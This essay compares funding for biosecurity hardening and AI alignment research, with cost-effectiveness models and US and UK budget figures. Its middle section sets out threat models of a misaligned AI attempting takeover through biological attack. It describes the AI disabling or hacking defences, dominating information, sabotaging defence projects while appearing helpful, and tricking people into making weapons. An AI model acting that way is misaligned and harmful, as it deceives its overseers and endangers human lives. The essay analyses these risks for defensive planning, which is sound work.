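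Biosecurity may be more tractable than AI alignment. Vaccines are an expensive defence. The United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, while a researcher made the similar horsepox virus for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks physical barriers improve the defender's position, because a good filter blocks a virus however it was designed. The defender also doesn't have to pay again for each new pathogen.

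Any numerical comparison requires some guesses. If doubling AI safety work prevents 3% of AI catastrophes, as Denkenberger and colleagues assumed, then doubling biosecurity work has to remove between 5.6% and 17% of biological extinction risk to match that. Suppose philanthropists have already spent $300 million on the worst biological risks and the hardening plan adds $1 billion, which is a little over two doublings. If the plan halves the risk, each doubling removes about 24%, which is more than enough. If it removes only a sixth of the risk, each doubling removes about 8%, which is enough if the biological risk is 3% but not if it is 1%.

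The answer depends just as much on the AI figure. If doubling AI safety work would prevent 10% of catastrophes instead of 3%, biosecurity would have to remove 19% to 56% of biological risk per doubling to match it. Even halving biological risk for $1 billion would then be enough only near the low end of that range.

These figures cover only one funder, and they change a lot when other funders' spending is included. The US government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Much of that went to problems that have little to do with extinction, so counting all of it would be a mistake, but some of it may fund work that a philanthropist would otherwise have to pay for. It is similarly unclear how much of AI companies' spending on alignment to count.

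| Spending included | AI spending per biosecurity dollar | Break-even tractability of biosecurity relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving only | $5.40 | 1.9–5.6 |
| Plus $351 million from AI companies | $10.80 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Plus $1 billion from AI companies | $20.80 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Plus 1% of US health-security spending | $1.80 | 5.6–17 |
| Plus 10% of US health-security spending | $0.26 | 39–117 |
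| Plus $1 billion from companies and 1% of US spending | $6.90 | 1.4–4.3 |

*Each row starts from Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments. Company amounts are illustrative, and the US total is for 2017.*

For hardening, counting 1% or less of the government money seems more reasonable than counting a tenth, which makes biosecurity look far too crowded to compete. If $1.3 billion a year were really going to work on the worst cases, it would be surprising for as few people to work on them full-time as Snyder-Beattie estimates.

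### Disputes over the size of the biological risk

Some people think 1–3% is much too high. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* uses deaths in epidemics and pandemics between 1500 and 2023 to estimate the risk, by fitting curves to the worst years and extending them. Critics could object that biotechnology will make future attacks worse than anything in the data, but the post argues that technology also became cheaper and more powerful during those five centuries, while deaths as a share of the population tended to fall.

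That point is fair for disease in general, but most of the technology was protecting people, and nobody was trying to spread a modern engineered virus. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar criticism of their own historical models, which leave out the possibility that advanced weapons will become much easier to build. They also argued that uncertainty about a very low estimate should usually raise it. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, but gives a 10% chance that it is 2%, should put the overall risk at about 0.2%.

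The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to debate existential risks and then estimate them. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If AI risk is 30%, biosecurity would have to be over 550 times as tractable for a dollar spent on it to do as much good, which is unrealistic.

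But the same superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. That is 38 times their biological risk, so biosecurity would have to be about seven times as tractable as AI safety to break even. The tournament's specialists put the risks at 3% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens, so biosecurity would need just over half the tractability of AI safety. Combining one group's low figure for biology with somebody else's high figure for AI makes biosecurity look worse than it does under either group's own estimates.

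Some critics of the tournament think even 0.01% is far too high for biological extinction risk, because killing everyone is so much harder than killing most people. Others doubt the superforecasters' judgement about new technology. In 2022 their median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in July 2025. That mistake is a reason to distrust their low figure for AI, and to some extent their figure for AI-assisted biological attacks, though it doesn't show how wrong they were about extinction.

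### Does money for alignment reduce the risk?

Spending on alignment achieves little if nobody knows how to align advanced AI. The field could spend years on methods that work for today's systems but fail for much more capable ones. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic model of how much society should spend on mitigation, finds that the spending isn't worthwhile in some scenarios, mainly when the extinction risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. People who expect AI to be very dangerous would reject the assumption of low risk, but they could still be funding methods that don't work.

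Alignment research could also do harm. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, which would bring in more customers and money and leave less time to solve the harder problems. In Rethink Priorities' model of this kind of backfire, a project that probably had some effect was worth an average of 1.6 basis points per $1 billion if it was 90% likely to reduce risk, and about half as much if it was 55% likely to.

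The average was still positive, but some donors particularly dislike the risk of making things worse. Even a little of that aversion made every project with a 45% chance of backfiring score worse than doing nothing in the model. Respirators seem less likely to backfire than a new AI training method, so a cautious donor might reasonably prefer to fund them. But some biosecurity work could backfire too, since research into how pathogens might evade defences could give an attacker ideas, and a country that felt well protected might take more risks.

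Alignment could still be a good use of money, since a small chance of preventing a very large risk can be worth a lot. If doubling alignment work has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 30% of AI catastrophes, it prevents 3% of them on average, which is the figure Denkenberger and colleagues use.

### Whether preventing extinction is enough

Some longtermists think that improving how AI turns out is worth more than preventing extinction. If a pandemic doesn't kill everyone, humanity still has to get through the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose the arrival of advanced AI has a 70% chance of going well. Cutting biological extinction risk by one percentage point then adds 0.7 points to the chance of a good future, while raising the chance that AI goes well by one point adds almost a full point. Under these assumptions, break-even tractability for biosecurity rises from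 1.9–5.6 to about 2.6–7.9.

The adjustment is larger for pessimists. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of going well should value surviving a pandemic a tenth as much as AI going well, because a world saved from a pandemic would probably be lost to AI anyway. That gives them a good reason to favour alignment, if they also think spending on it can improve the odds.

A more speculative argument is that if humanity dies out, aliens might eventually settle most of the space that humans would have settled, and might do roughly as much good with it. Proponents have guessed that aliens would recover about 84% of the resources and use them at least 90% as well. Extinction would then lose only about a quarter of the value it is usually assumed to lose. A misaligned AI, by contrast, might spread through space itself and keep the aliens out. Applying both this discount and the 70% chance raises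 biosecurity's break-even tractability to between 11 and 32.

If a disease killed only humans, another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth should remain habitable. A hostile AI would probably prevent that. Mirror bacteria might too, if they killed many animals and plants.

I wouldn't let either argument decide a budget. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so the 90% figure is close to a guess. In both arguments, the deaths of 8 billion people count as a minor part of the loss, which many people would reject. Hardening could also improve how AI turns out, as well as preventing extinction, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population could leave governments weaker, poorer and less willing to cooperate just when they had to decide how to control AI.

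Philosophers also disagree about how much the distant future is worth. If humanity faces the same risk every century, removing this century's risk adds only one more century of expected value, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* questions calculations that multiply a small reduction in risk by the value of an enormous future. But valuing the future less lowers the estimated value of biosecurity and alignment in about the same proportion, so it barely affects the choice between them.

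*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that, counting only people alive today, reducing existential risk costs about $10,000 per life-year, which is much less cost-effective than the best global health charities. By that standard, a biosecurity grant that takes money from malaria nets could be a mistake even if it takes nothing from alignment research.

### How short AI timelines affect the comparison

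The 1–3% biological estimate covers our lifetimes, but hardening may matter for only part of that time. Suppose the risk is 2%, spread evenly over 50 years, and that within five years AI either makes pandemics easy to stop or takes over. Only a tenth of the risk, or 0.2%, would fall in those five years. Against a 30% AI risk, biosecurity would have to be about 28 times as tractable to break even. Respirators would also be unneeded for most of their 20-year shelf life.

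The risk may not be spread evenly, though, because AI could help attackers well before it can protect everyone from them. If half of the 2% risk falls within those five years, biosecurity breaks even if it is 5.6 times as tractable as AI safety. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would be worth sprinting to prepare for.

Short timelines also make some alignment spending less useful. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that each recruit would eventually add 2.3 researchers to the field, counting the recruit. If dangerous AI is five years away and a recruit brings in nobody else, the recruit does less than half as much good as in their model. Spending on computing power, or on experienced researchers who can start immediately, would lose less of its value than spending on training students.

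How soon a grant made in 2027 takes effect could matter more than which field it funds. A respirator protects someone as soon as it arrives, while a new sensor may take years to develop. In alignment, an established team with a good experiment ready to run could use the money the month it arrived.

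## How much biosecurity counts as protection against misaligned AI

The comparisons so far mostly treat biosecurity and alignment as addressing separate problems. If respirators and clean air also make an AI takeover less likely, a biosecurity dollar does some of the same good as alignment research. That raises *b*, so a larger share of biosecurity money would have to come out of alignment before the spending did net harm.

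The 1–3% estimate of biological risk probably leaves this benefit out, as Cotra guessed. Cotra didn't think this made a huge difference, because biological weapons are only one path to takeover. Snyder-Beattie's *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* makes the omission less certain. He writes that most existential biological risk probably comes from indirect routes, and that some of the hardest to rule out involve AI takeover, several competing AIs, or AIs making threats. If his 1–3% includes those routes, adding a separate benefit for protection against takeover would count some of it twice.

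### The credit as a product

The credit that hardening earns against takeover depends on four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover.
- *q* is the chance that the attempt relies on a biological attack, or the threat of one.
- *r* is the cut in that attack's chance of success, in percentage points.
- *s* is the chance that the AI has no equally good alternative.

credit = *p* × *q* × *r* × *s*

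Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the values here are only illustrative. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 25%, the chance of an attempt that relies on biology is 5%. If such an attack succeeds 60% of the time without hardening and 30% of the time with it, *r* is 30 percentage points. Hardening then prevents takeover in 1.5% of possible futures, assuming the AI has no other way to win. If *s* is 40%, the AI has an equally good alternative in the other 60% of cases, and hardening prevents takeover in only 0.6% of possible futures.

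Halving a biological risk of 1–3% lowers it by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The takeover credit would therefore add 120% to the value of hardening if the risk is 1%, and 40% if it is 3%. If an alignment dollar was worth three hardening dollars before the credit, the break-even displacement share rises from 33% to 73% in the first case and to 47% in the second. Both are above the rough range of 17% to 42% for displacement at Coefficient Giving.

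But the example also implies a 3% chance of a successful biological takeover without hardening (5% × 60%), which equals the top of Snyder-Beattie's range. Either his range leaves out takeover, as Cotra guessed, or he would consider these inputs too high.

Since the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the credit. The input that matters most is the one people disagree about most.

| Input | Low value | Credit | High value | Credit |
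|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, takeover attempt | 5% | 0.15 | 40% | 1.2 |
| *q*, reliance on biology | 10% | 0.24 | 50% | 1.2 |
| *r*, cut in success | 10 points | 0.2 | 60 points | 1.2 |
| *s*, no equally good alternative | 2% | 0.03 | 80% | 1.2 |

*Credit in percentage points, changing one input at a time. Illustrative values.*

Someone who expects a superintelligence to have many ways of winning could easily put *s* at 2% or lower. At 2%, the credit is 0.03 points, which adds only 2% to 6% to the value of hardening. People also disagree enormously about *p*, but *p* matters less to the choice between the two fields because the value of alignment research rises and falls with it too.

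### Discouraging an attack

The example assumes that the AI attacks regardless of hardening, and that hardening sometimes makes the attack fail. Hardening could protect more than this if it also deters the AI from attacking. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that defences could work as "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment.

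Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes a similar argument about an AI that already holds a powerful position. He accepts that a biological war against such an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter the AI from attacking. That standard is much easier to meet than protecting everyone.

In a simple model, an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and the current situation at 50, so it attacks only if its chance of success is above 50%. If hardening cuts that chance from 60% to 40%, the AI doesn't attack. A 20-point cut in its chance of success therefore lowers the risk of takeover by 60 points, from 60% to zero.

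Deterrence works much less well on an AI with little to lose. Snyder-Beattie described one that has escaped from a laboratory, isn't wildly superintelligent, and expects other companies to build more powerful AIs soon. It might attempt a biological attack even with only a small chance of success. If it values waiting at 2, it will attack whether its chance of success is 20% or 5%. Masks then help only by physically protecting people, which lowers the attack's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

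Deterrence also depends on the AI knowing about the stockpile and not expecting to sabotage it. An AI that holds back may be waiting for a better opportunity or preparing a different kind of attack, so the formula still needs *s*.

### How well the defences might hold

Buterin offers rough numbers that bear on *r*. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by 1.5. Buterin thinks the combined factor of 18 would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. An AI would presumably not choose an existing disease, but the calculation also leaves out respirators, which would reduce the spread further.

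General defences also deal with one kind of substitution, where an attacker changes the pathogen. Any pathogen has to enter a human body, and Snyder-Beattie considers the airway the hardest entrance to block. He estimates that attacks on people, rather than on crops or the environment, account for more than 95% of existential biological risk. If he's right, an AI can't get round good physical barriers just by redesigning the pathogen.

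A misaligned AI might be able to disable biosecurity defences. Buterin says collective defences would work only under three conditions: the hostile AI doesn't control all the forces responsible for physical security, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and doesn't dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, all three would hold about a third of the time, and a 30-point cut in risk would shrink to about 10 points.

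The conditions threaten some parts of the hardening plan more than others. A detection network runs on software that can be hacked, and a central stockpile is useful only if officials are willing to open it. Respirators that people already keep at home have neither weakness. How much a mask program counts as protection against misaligned AI may therefore depend on where the masks are as well as how many there are.

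Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours about other weaknesses in his plan. A hostile AI might combine a biological attack with cyberattacks or drones, which would make defence much more complicated. The plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the first attack, but an AI hidden on many servers could keep attacking, perhaps by tricking people into making weapons they believed were medicines. More people might also have to leave home than in an ordinary pandemic, to repair computer systems or shut down data centres, so a stockpile sized for power and water workers could be too small.

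### The substitution objection

Biosecurity protects against a misaligned AI only if a biological attack was the AI's best plan. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of, so showing that one method would fail is little reassurance. Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including a biological one, if a friendly AI helped and was close enough behind the misaligned one in ability. But he still expected the stronger AI to outthink or sabotage its rival.

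Others think biology is the only route with a decent chance of working in the near future. That would put *q* and *s* close to 100%. With the other inputs unchanged, the credit would be almost 6 points, ten times the figure in the example. People disagree partly because they have different AI systems in mind, and a system only slightly more capable than people has fewer options than one that is far more capable.

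An alternative plan can reduce the credit even if it is worse than the original biological plan. If hardening cuts the biological plan's chance of success from 60% to 30% and the next-best plan has a 50% chance, the AI switches plans and loses only 10 percentage points instead of 30. The four-part formula still gives full credit in this case because it counts only equally good alternatives. To correct this, *s* must be the average share of the benefit that remains after the AI switches plans, which is a third here.

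Alignment research avoids this problem because an AI with no motive to take over won't try by any route. If attempts succeed 60% of the time whatever the method, alignment research that prevents one attempt in twenty lowers *p*, the chance of an attempt, from 20% to 19%. That lowers the chance of takeover by 0.6 percentage points, the same as the whole hardening credit.

The hardening plan costs under $1 billion apart from medicines, so a credit of 0.6 percentage points is worth at least 60 basis points per $1 billion. Impact List's default settings imply about 7 basis points per $1 billion for AI safety work. It would be surprising if masks were more than eight times as cost-effective at preventing AI catastrophe as work aimed directly at it, which is a reason to suspect that the example is too generous. Lowering *s* to about 5%, or applying a heavy discount for problems with handing out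 and wearing the masks, would make the two estimates roughly equal.

People could also survive an AI's attack and still lose control to it. Kokotajlo thinks defences like Buterin's could prevent a sudden, total AI victory, but wouldn't stop the AI from winning a longer war. A country whose power grid and computers survived would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones. If the survivors lost that war, the defences would have saved perhaps billions of lives without preventing an existential catastrophe. Only the part of *r* that leaves humans in charge should count as reducing existential risk.

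### Who builds the defences

Many of the technologies in Buterin's reply don't exist yet, and AI would have to invent or install them. Buterin thinks this is feasible. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside in factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and lamps in buildings. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would leave a friendly AI too far behind. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seems acceptable when taking over and building physical defences both take years.

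The leading AI systems may all be misaligned, in which case they could produce poor versions of whatever defences would stop them. Davidson suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether this was sabotage.

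This dispute strengthens the case for buying equipment early rather than promising it for later. People already know how to make respirators and air filters, so a stockpile finished in 2027 doesn't depend on the honesty of an AI in 2030. Snyder-Beattie adds that AI speeds up design more than manufacturing. A hostile system could design weapons faster than a friendly one could produce masks, even if the friendly one were smarter.

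### When alignment partly fails

Wiblin put to Snyder-Beattie an all-or-nothing version of the objection, in which hardening achieves nothing whether or not powerful AI turns out to be aligned. The argument is that aligned AI will invent better defences than ours, and that our defences won't be enough against misaligned AI that wants to kill us.

Snyder-Beattie replied that many outcomes fall between these. Developers might align most systems but not all, or a misaligned system might act before it was powerful enough to be sure of winning. Kokotajlo's own position allows for some of these outcomes, since he thinks the world might cope with misaligned AIs that aren't the most powerful ones. Hardening could help the world do so.

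The formula shows how much the result depends on these weaker systems. The table splits the 20% chance of an attempt equally between a weaker AI and a highly capable one. Across the two, reliance on biology, the cut in success and the lack of an equally good alternative each have the same average as in the original example.

| | Weaker AI | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover attempt | 10% | 10% |
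| Reliance on biology | 40% | 10% |
| Success without hardening | 20% | 90% |
| Success with hardening | 5% | 45% |
| No equally good alternative | 75% | 5% |
| Credit | 0.45 points | 0.02 points |

*Illustrative values.*

The total is 0.47 points, a little below the original 0.6, and about 95% of it comes from the weaker AI. Hardening therefore deserves a good deal of credit if we expect clumsy early attempts, even though most of them would have failed anyway, but almost none if we expect the first serious attempt to come from a vastly superhuman system.

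The credit for hardening is therefore largest when alignment research has made some progress but not enough. It is zero if alignment succeeds completely, because *p* is zero, and close to zero if alignment fails in the most powerful systems, because *s* is close to zero.

Some dangerous AIs would not be misaligned in the usual sense. Snyder-Beattie mentioned ChaosGPT, a system that somebody set up to destroy humanity but that wasn't capable of it. A respirator would help against a more capable version, but research on making AIs follow their users' intentions wouldn't, because the system would already be doing what its user intended. However, this is human misuse, which Cotra thought the 1–3% estimate already included, so it shouldn't be counted again in the takeover credit.

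### Dickens's argument about timing

The speed of AI progress affects the two risks in opposite directions. Michael Dickens argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) that AI will speed up biology in general, so the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen will arrive sooner, even if the AI refuses to help anyone build one. The danger lasts until an AI is powerful enough to prevent such attacks, which Dickens thinks would require it to control more or less everything.

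A short gap between these two points means less biological risk, but it also leaves little time to solve alignment. AI-driven biological risk is therefore lowest in scenarios where takeover risk is highest, and people who worry less about takeover because they expect slow progress should worry more about pandemics. Although Dickens was arguing against rushing to build superintelligence to reduce biological risk, rather than about how to divide grants, the argument has consequences for both budgets.

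Suppose the gap lasts one year in a fast world and ten years in a slow one, with a biological risk of 0.3% a year in both. Suppose also that the takeover risk is 40% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. The takeover risk is then 133 times the total biological risk in the fast world but only 3.3 times in the slow one. If AI safety gets 5.4 times as much money as biosecurity and the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does about 25 times as much good in AI safety in the fast world, but 1.6 times as much good in biosecurity in the slow one.

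A funder who thinks the two worlds are equally likely faces an average risk of 25% from AI takeover and 1.65% from a biological disaster, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Under the logarithmic model, that is also the best ratio of spending. If biosecurity is three times as tractable, the best ratio falls to 5 to 1, close to what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025. The funder should pay for both, but the opposite movement of the two risks doesn't raise the average value of either. It mainly means that the funder can't consistently dismiss takeover because progress will be slow and also dismiss a biological disaster because progress will be fast.

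Hardening's value against AI takeover probably depends on the speed of AI progress in the same way as its value against ordinary biological risk. If progress is slow, there are more years in which misaligned systems are dangerous but still limited, and hardening is best at stopping such systems. If progress is fast, it could take only months to go from systems that might need biological weapons to systems with many alternatives. Counting protection against takeover therefore makes the case for hardening depend even more on slow progress, and adds little to it if progress is fast.

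Critics of Dickens's post said it assumed that AI would accelerate dangerous research but not the institutions that manage it. One suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defence, which could gain a lot of time. If that worked, a slow world would be safer from pandemics than Dickens expects. Another pointed to cybersecurity, where a small head start lets defenders use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. A small head start would help less in biology, because respirators have to be manufactured, while a software fix can reach millions of computers overnight.

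## Whether public budgets should pay for biosecurity

If governments paid for respirators and air cleaning, philanthropists would have less reason to, and some of the money they saved might go to alignment research. The economic case for public funding is strong because protection from pandemics is largely a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. For example, a respirator that keeps a power station engineer at work helps maintain everyone's electricity supply, and no company can charge the public for preventing an outbreak. Private buyers therefore tend to spend too little, and tax funding is the usual remedy. Governments also have practical advantages because they already buy vaccines and masks, can distribute them in an emergency, and can set air-quality rules for buildings.

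Governments have far more money than philanthropic funders. The US health department received $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025 for vaccines, drugs and related defences, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). That is about 100 times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025.

### What the United States spends

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of the health department that prepares for emergencies. Its research arm, BARDA, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. The Project BioShield fund makes the first purchases, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores the products and replaces them when they expire. For fiscal 2026, ASPR (2026) lists $3.2 billion for these three programmes and pandemic influenza. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* sets out the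 White House's proposed cuts.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 proposed | 2026 enacted | 2027 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 654 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 725 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | – | 308 | 308 |

*Millions of dollars. US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.*

The White House has asked for the same BARDA and BioShield budgets two years running. Congress refused the first time and gave both programmes small increases. About $105 million of the BARDA cut in the 2027 column is staff costs that would move to another budget line, so the actual cut would be slightly smaller, at about 28%.

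The request would raise the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line from $10 million to $327 million, but the new money appears to be for securing supplies of drug ingredients and making more medicines in the United States. That might help in a pandemic, but it isn't what most people would expect from the name.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November. The House committee's bill would add $105 million for ASPR's medical countermeasures and $184 million for readiness programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) (Traders Union, *House Appropriations Committee advances FY27 labor, health and education spending bill*). The bill would still cut the CDC as a whole by $1 billion (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*). The President had proposed cutting the CDC by nearly half, according to the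 social science association COSSA. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health and defence bills on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

The armed forces have separate budgets. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.61 billion for its Chemical and Biological Defense Program and $708 million for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to prevent attacks with biological and other weapons. Both requests were lower than the previous year's, and neither is only for biological threats.

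### How much of it is for the worst case

Very little of this money is specifically for a pathogen that could threaten human survival. BARDA's programme for "Disease X", a placeholder name for a disease nobody has identified yet, received $10 million in 2026. That is under 1% of BARDA's budget and 0.3% of the total for the four programmes in the table.

Counting only Disease X is too strict, because some other work would also help against an unknown pathogen. ASPR estimates in its five-year plan that the health agencies need $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, about 65% of it for emerging diseases and tools that work against many threats. Subtracting influenza ($15.65 billion), broad-spectrum antimicrobials ($4.46 billion) and research on particular families of virus ($1.42 billion) from that share leaves about $22 billion, a third of the total. But the $22 billion is what the agencies think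 they need, which is far more than they have, and it includes products such as burn treatments and blood products.

ASPR estimates the gap between need and funding at $33.5 billion. It measured the gap against the President's proposed 2026 budget, which was lower than the one Congress passed. If BARDA, BioShield, influenza and the stockpile kept their enacted 2026 funding until 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2.7 billion but remain above $30 billion.

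Most of the plan is medical. The closest thing to hardening is a CDC proposal to research and certify respirators. More money for the existing programmes wouldn't necessarily change this. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition that lobbies for biodefence funding, wants $4.4 billion for the same four programmes in 2027, 37% more than they got in 2026. It describes the full amount as money for medical countermeasures or vaccine manufacturing.

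British budgets have the same problem with labels. The UK government's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025) announced a national biosecurity centre that will replace ageing laboratories for animal disease in Surrey. Animal disease laboratories matter because many human epidemics start in animals, but they would do little to protect power workers from an engineered virus. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* offered up to £2 million in 2026 for new ideas on detecting, preventing and responding to biological threats.

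### Why health agencies neglect it

American biodefence is organised around known threats. The Department of Homeland Security decides which agents, such as anthrax and smallpox, are a material threat to the country, and BioShield buys products against them. ASPR says BARDA's current funding doesn't let it buy products for emerging diseases. It can help with those diseases only through work on listed threats, influenza or general-purpose tools. Outside groups often count BARDA's achievements by disease too. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, credits it with at least 127 products for COVID-19, at least 93 for drug-resistant infections and six approved products for Ebola and related viruses.

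A disaster can skew public biosecurity spending towards the threat that caused it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year, and reached nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of the money went to defences against anthrax. For about a decade, nearly half of the national medical stockpile's budget went on an anthrax vaccine from a single manufacturer, which had raised the price by 800% since 1998. Another attack might likewise lead governments to spend heavily on preventing the same kind of attack.

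Annual budgets are a poor fit for equipment that could sit in a warehouse for 20 years. An official who postpones a purchase until next year will almost certainly face no consequences, and next year's official can reason the same way. Suppliers also have trouble planning when the White House proposes to cut their main customer's budget by a third and Congress rejects the cut months later. Holohan reports in *Final and Steady* that the 2026 health budget became law on 3 February, four months late.

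The politics of COVID-19 add to the difficulty. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, withdrew about $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest vaccines to make for a new virus. Masks were a bitter partisan issue during the pandemic, so few politicians may want to propose buying 30 million of them.

Finally, preparing for a possible future disease competes for money with fighting current ones. The House committee's 2027 bill would give labour, health and education programmes 3% less than in 2026, so extra money for one of them generally means less for another. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* described widespread criticism of preparedness cuts during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola. Those outbreaks are a good argument for preparedness, but they also give officials an urgent reason to spend the money on hantavirus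 and Ebola.

### Whether preparedness is worth the money

Governments don't have to worry about extinction to find preparedness worthwhile. By one rough estimate, it costs about $420 per healthy year of life saved, ignoring future generations. The same estimate has GiveWell's best charities saving a healthy year for about $100, so a donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer malaria nets. But rich countries often value preventing a death at between $1 million and $10 million. If preventing a death saves 51 healthy years, that is roughly $20,000 to $200,000 per healthy year, so preparedness is worth between 46 and 460 times its cost.

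A government would judge the same programme by a different standard from a charity. A programme that is a quarter as cost-effective as malaria nets can still be a bargain for a finance ministry, because the ministry would not otherwise spend that money on malaria nets.

Respirators can pass a government's cost-benefit test even with modest assumptions. Suppose the United States spends $500 million on a stockpile of respirators that lasts 20 years, with a 1% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans. If the respirators prevent only 1% of the deaths, each pandemic would kill 10,000 fewer people, and the stockpile would save 2,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $20 billion, or 40 times the cost. Discounting future benefits by 5% a year reduces this to about 25 times the cost.

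| Change to the assumptions | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None, after discounting | $25 |
| A life is worth $1 million | $2.50 |
| 10% chance that officials distribute the masks properly | $2.50 |
| Masks cost $50 each, or $1.5 billion in total | $8 |
| A life is worth $1 million and masks cost $50 each | $0.80 |

*Illustrative values. The calculation leaves out storage and distribution costs, economic losses and any reduction in extinction risk.*

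The case for the purchase fails only if two of these assumptions prove unfavorable at once, and even then the economic losses from a pandemic might justify it. For comparison, ASPR expects to need $367.5 million over five years to replace supplies of a single anthrax drug, nearly three quarters of the price of the respirators.

A national government has little reason to count the benefits of its biosecurity spending to foreigners, so countries together may spend too little even if each one acts sensibly. International funds are meant to help. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. Germany, Japan, Norway and the Gates and Wellcome foundations launched it in 2017 with $460 million. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, started in 2022 with about $1.4 billion in pledges to improve disease surveillance,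 laboratories and health workforces in poorer countries.

Some national budgets also pay for work abroad. The House bill would keep the CDC's global health programmes at $693 million in 2027, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*. The Senate committee wants to give global health $4.6 billion more than the President requested, for vaccines, nutrition and the health of mothers and children. This spending is valuable, but most of it is for illnesses people have now.

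### Britain's October package

Britain announced money for biosecurity and AI safety in the same package, which makes it a useful test of whether they compete for public funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million to set up an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and researches their risks, gets an additional £120 million.

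The lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Both tasks are part of the hardening plan. The package is explicitly about new dangers from AI, but neither announcement mentions physical defences such as masks or indoor air protections.

Both fields gained, and biosecurity got about £1.40 for every £1 that went to the institute. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, budgeted more than five times as much for AI safety as for biosecurity in 2025. But these sums may not be comparable because, as Stan points out, the government gave no time period for the lab's £100 million.

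Nobody outside the Treasury knows what would have happened to the money without the lab. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the package at £621 million by adding up its items, though the government gave no such total. Suppose that was a fixed budget, and that without the biosecurity programme its £165 million would have gone to the other items in proportion. The institute would have received about 26% of that £165 million. If a fifth of the institute's extra money went to alignment research, the displacement share for alignment would be about 5%. The rest would have gone to things like cyber defence, chip design and investment in British AI companies.

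That share is well below the rough range of 17% to 42% for Coefficient Giving, because the government's budget pays for many other things. It could be lower still if the AI connection persuaded the Treasury to fund biosecurity it would otherwise have ignored. But the AI minister presented the lab as helping Britain lead the world in AI safety. If ministers think a biosecurity lab has dealt with AI safety, they may feel less pressure to fund work on misalignment.

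The credits and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to £100 million each, cost the companies much less than that if the computers would otherwise stand idle. If computing power is scarce, the lab's work displaces another use of it, which could be safety research but is more likely to be use by paying customers.

Competition for staff may be more serious. The government wants the lab to attract leading technical people from industry and universities, as the AI Security Institute has done. A machine-learning researcher willing to leave industry for public service could reasonably choose either the lab or the Institute. British biosecurity could therefore take people from AI safety even if it takes almost no money.

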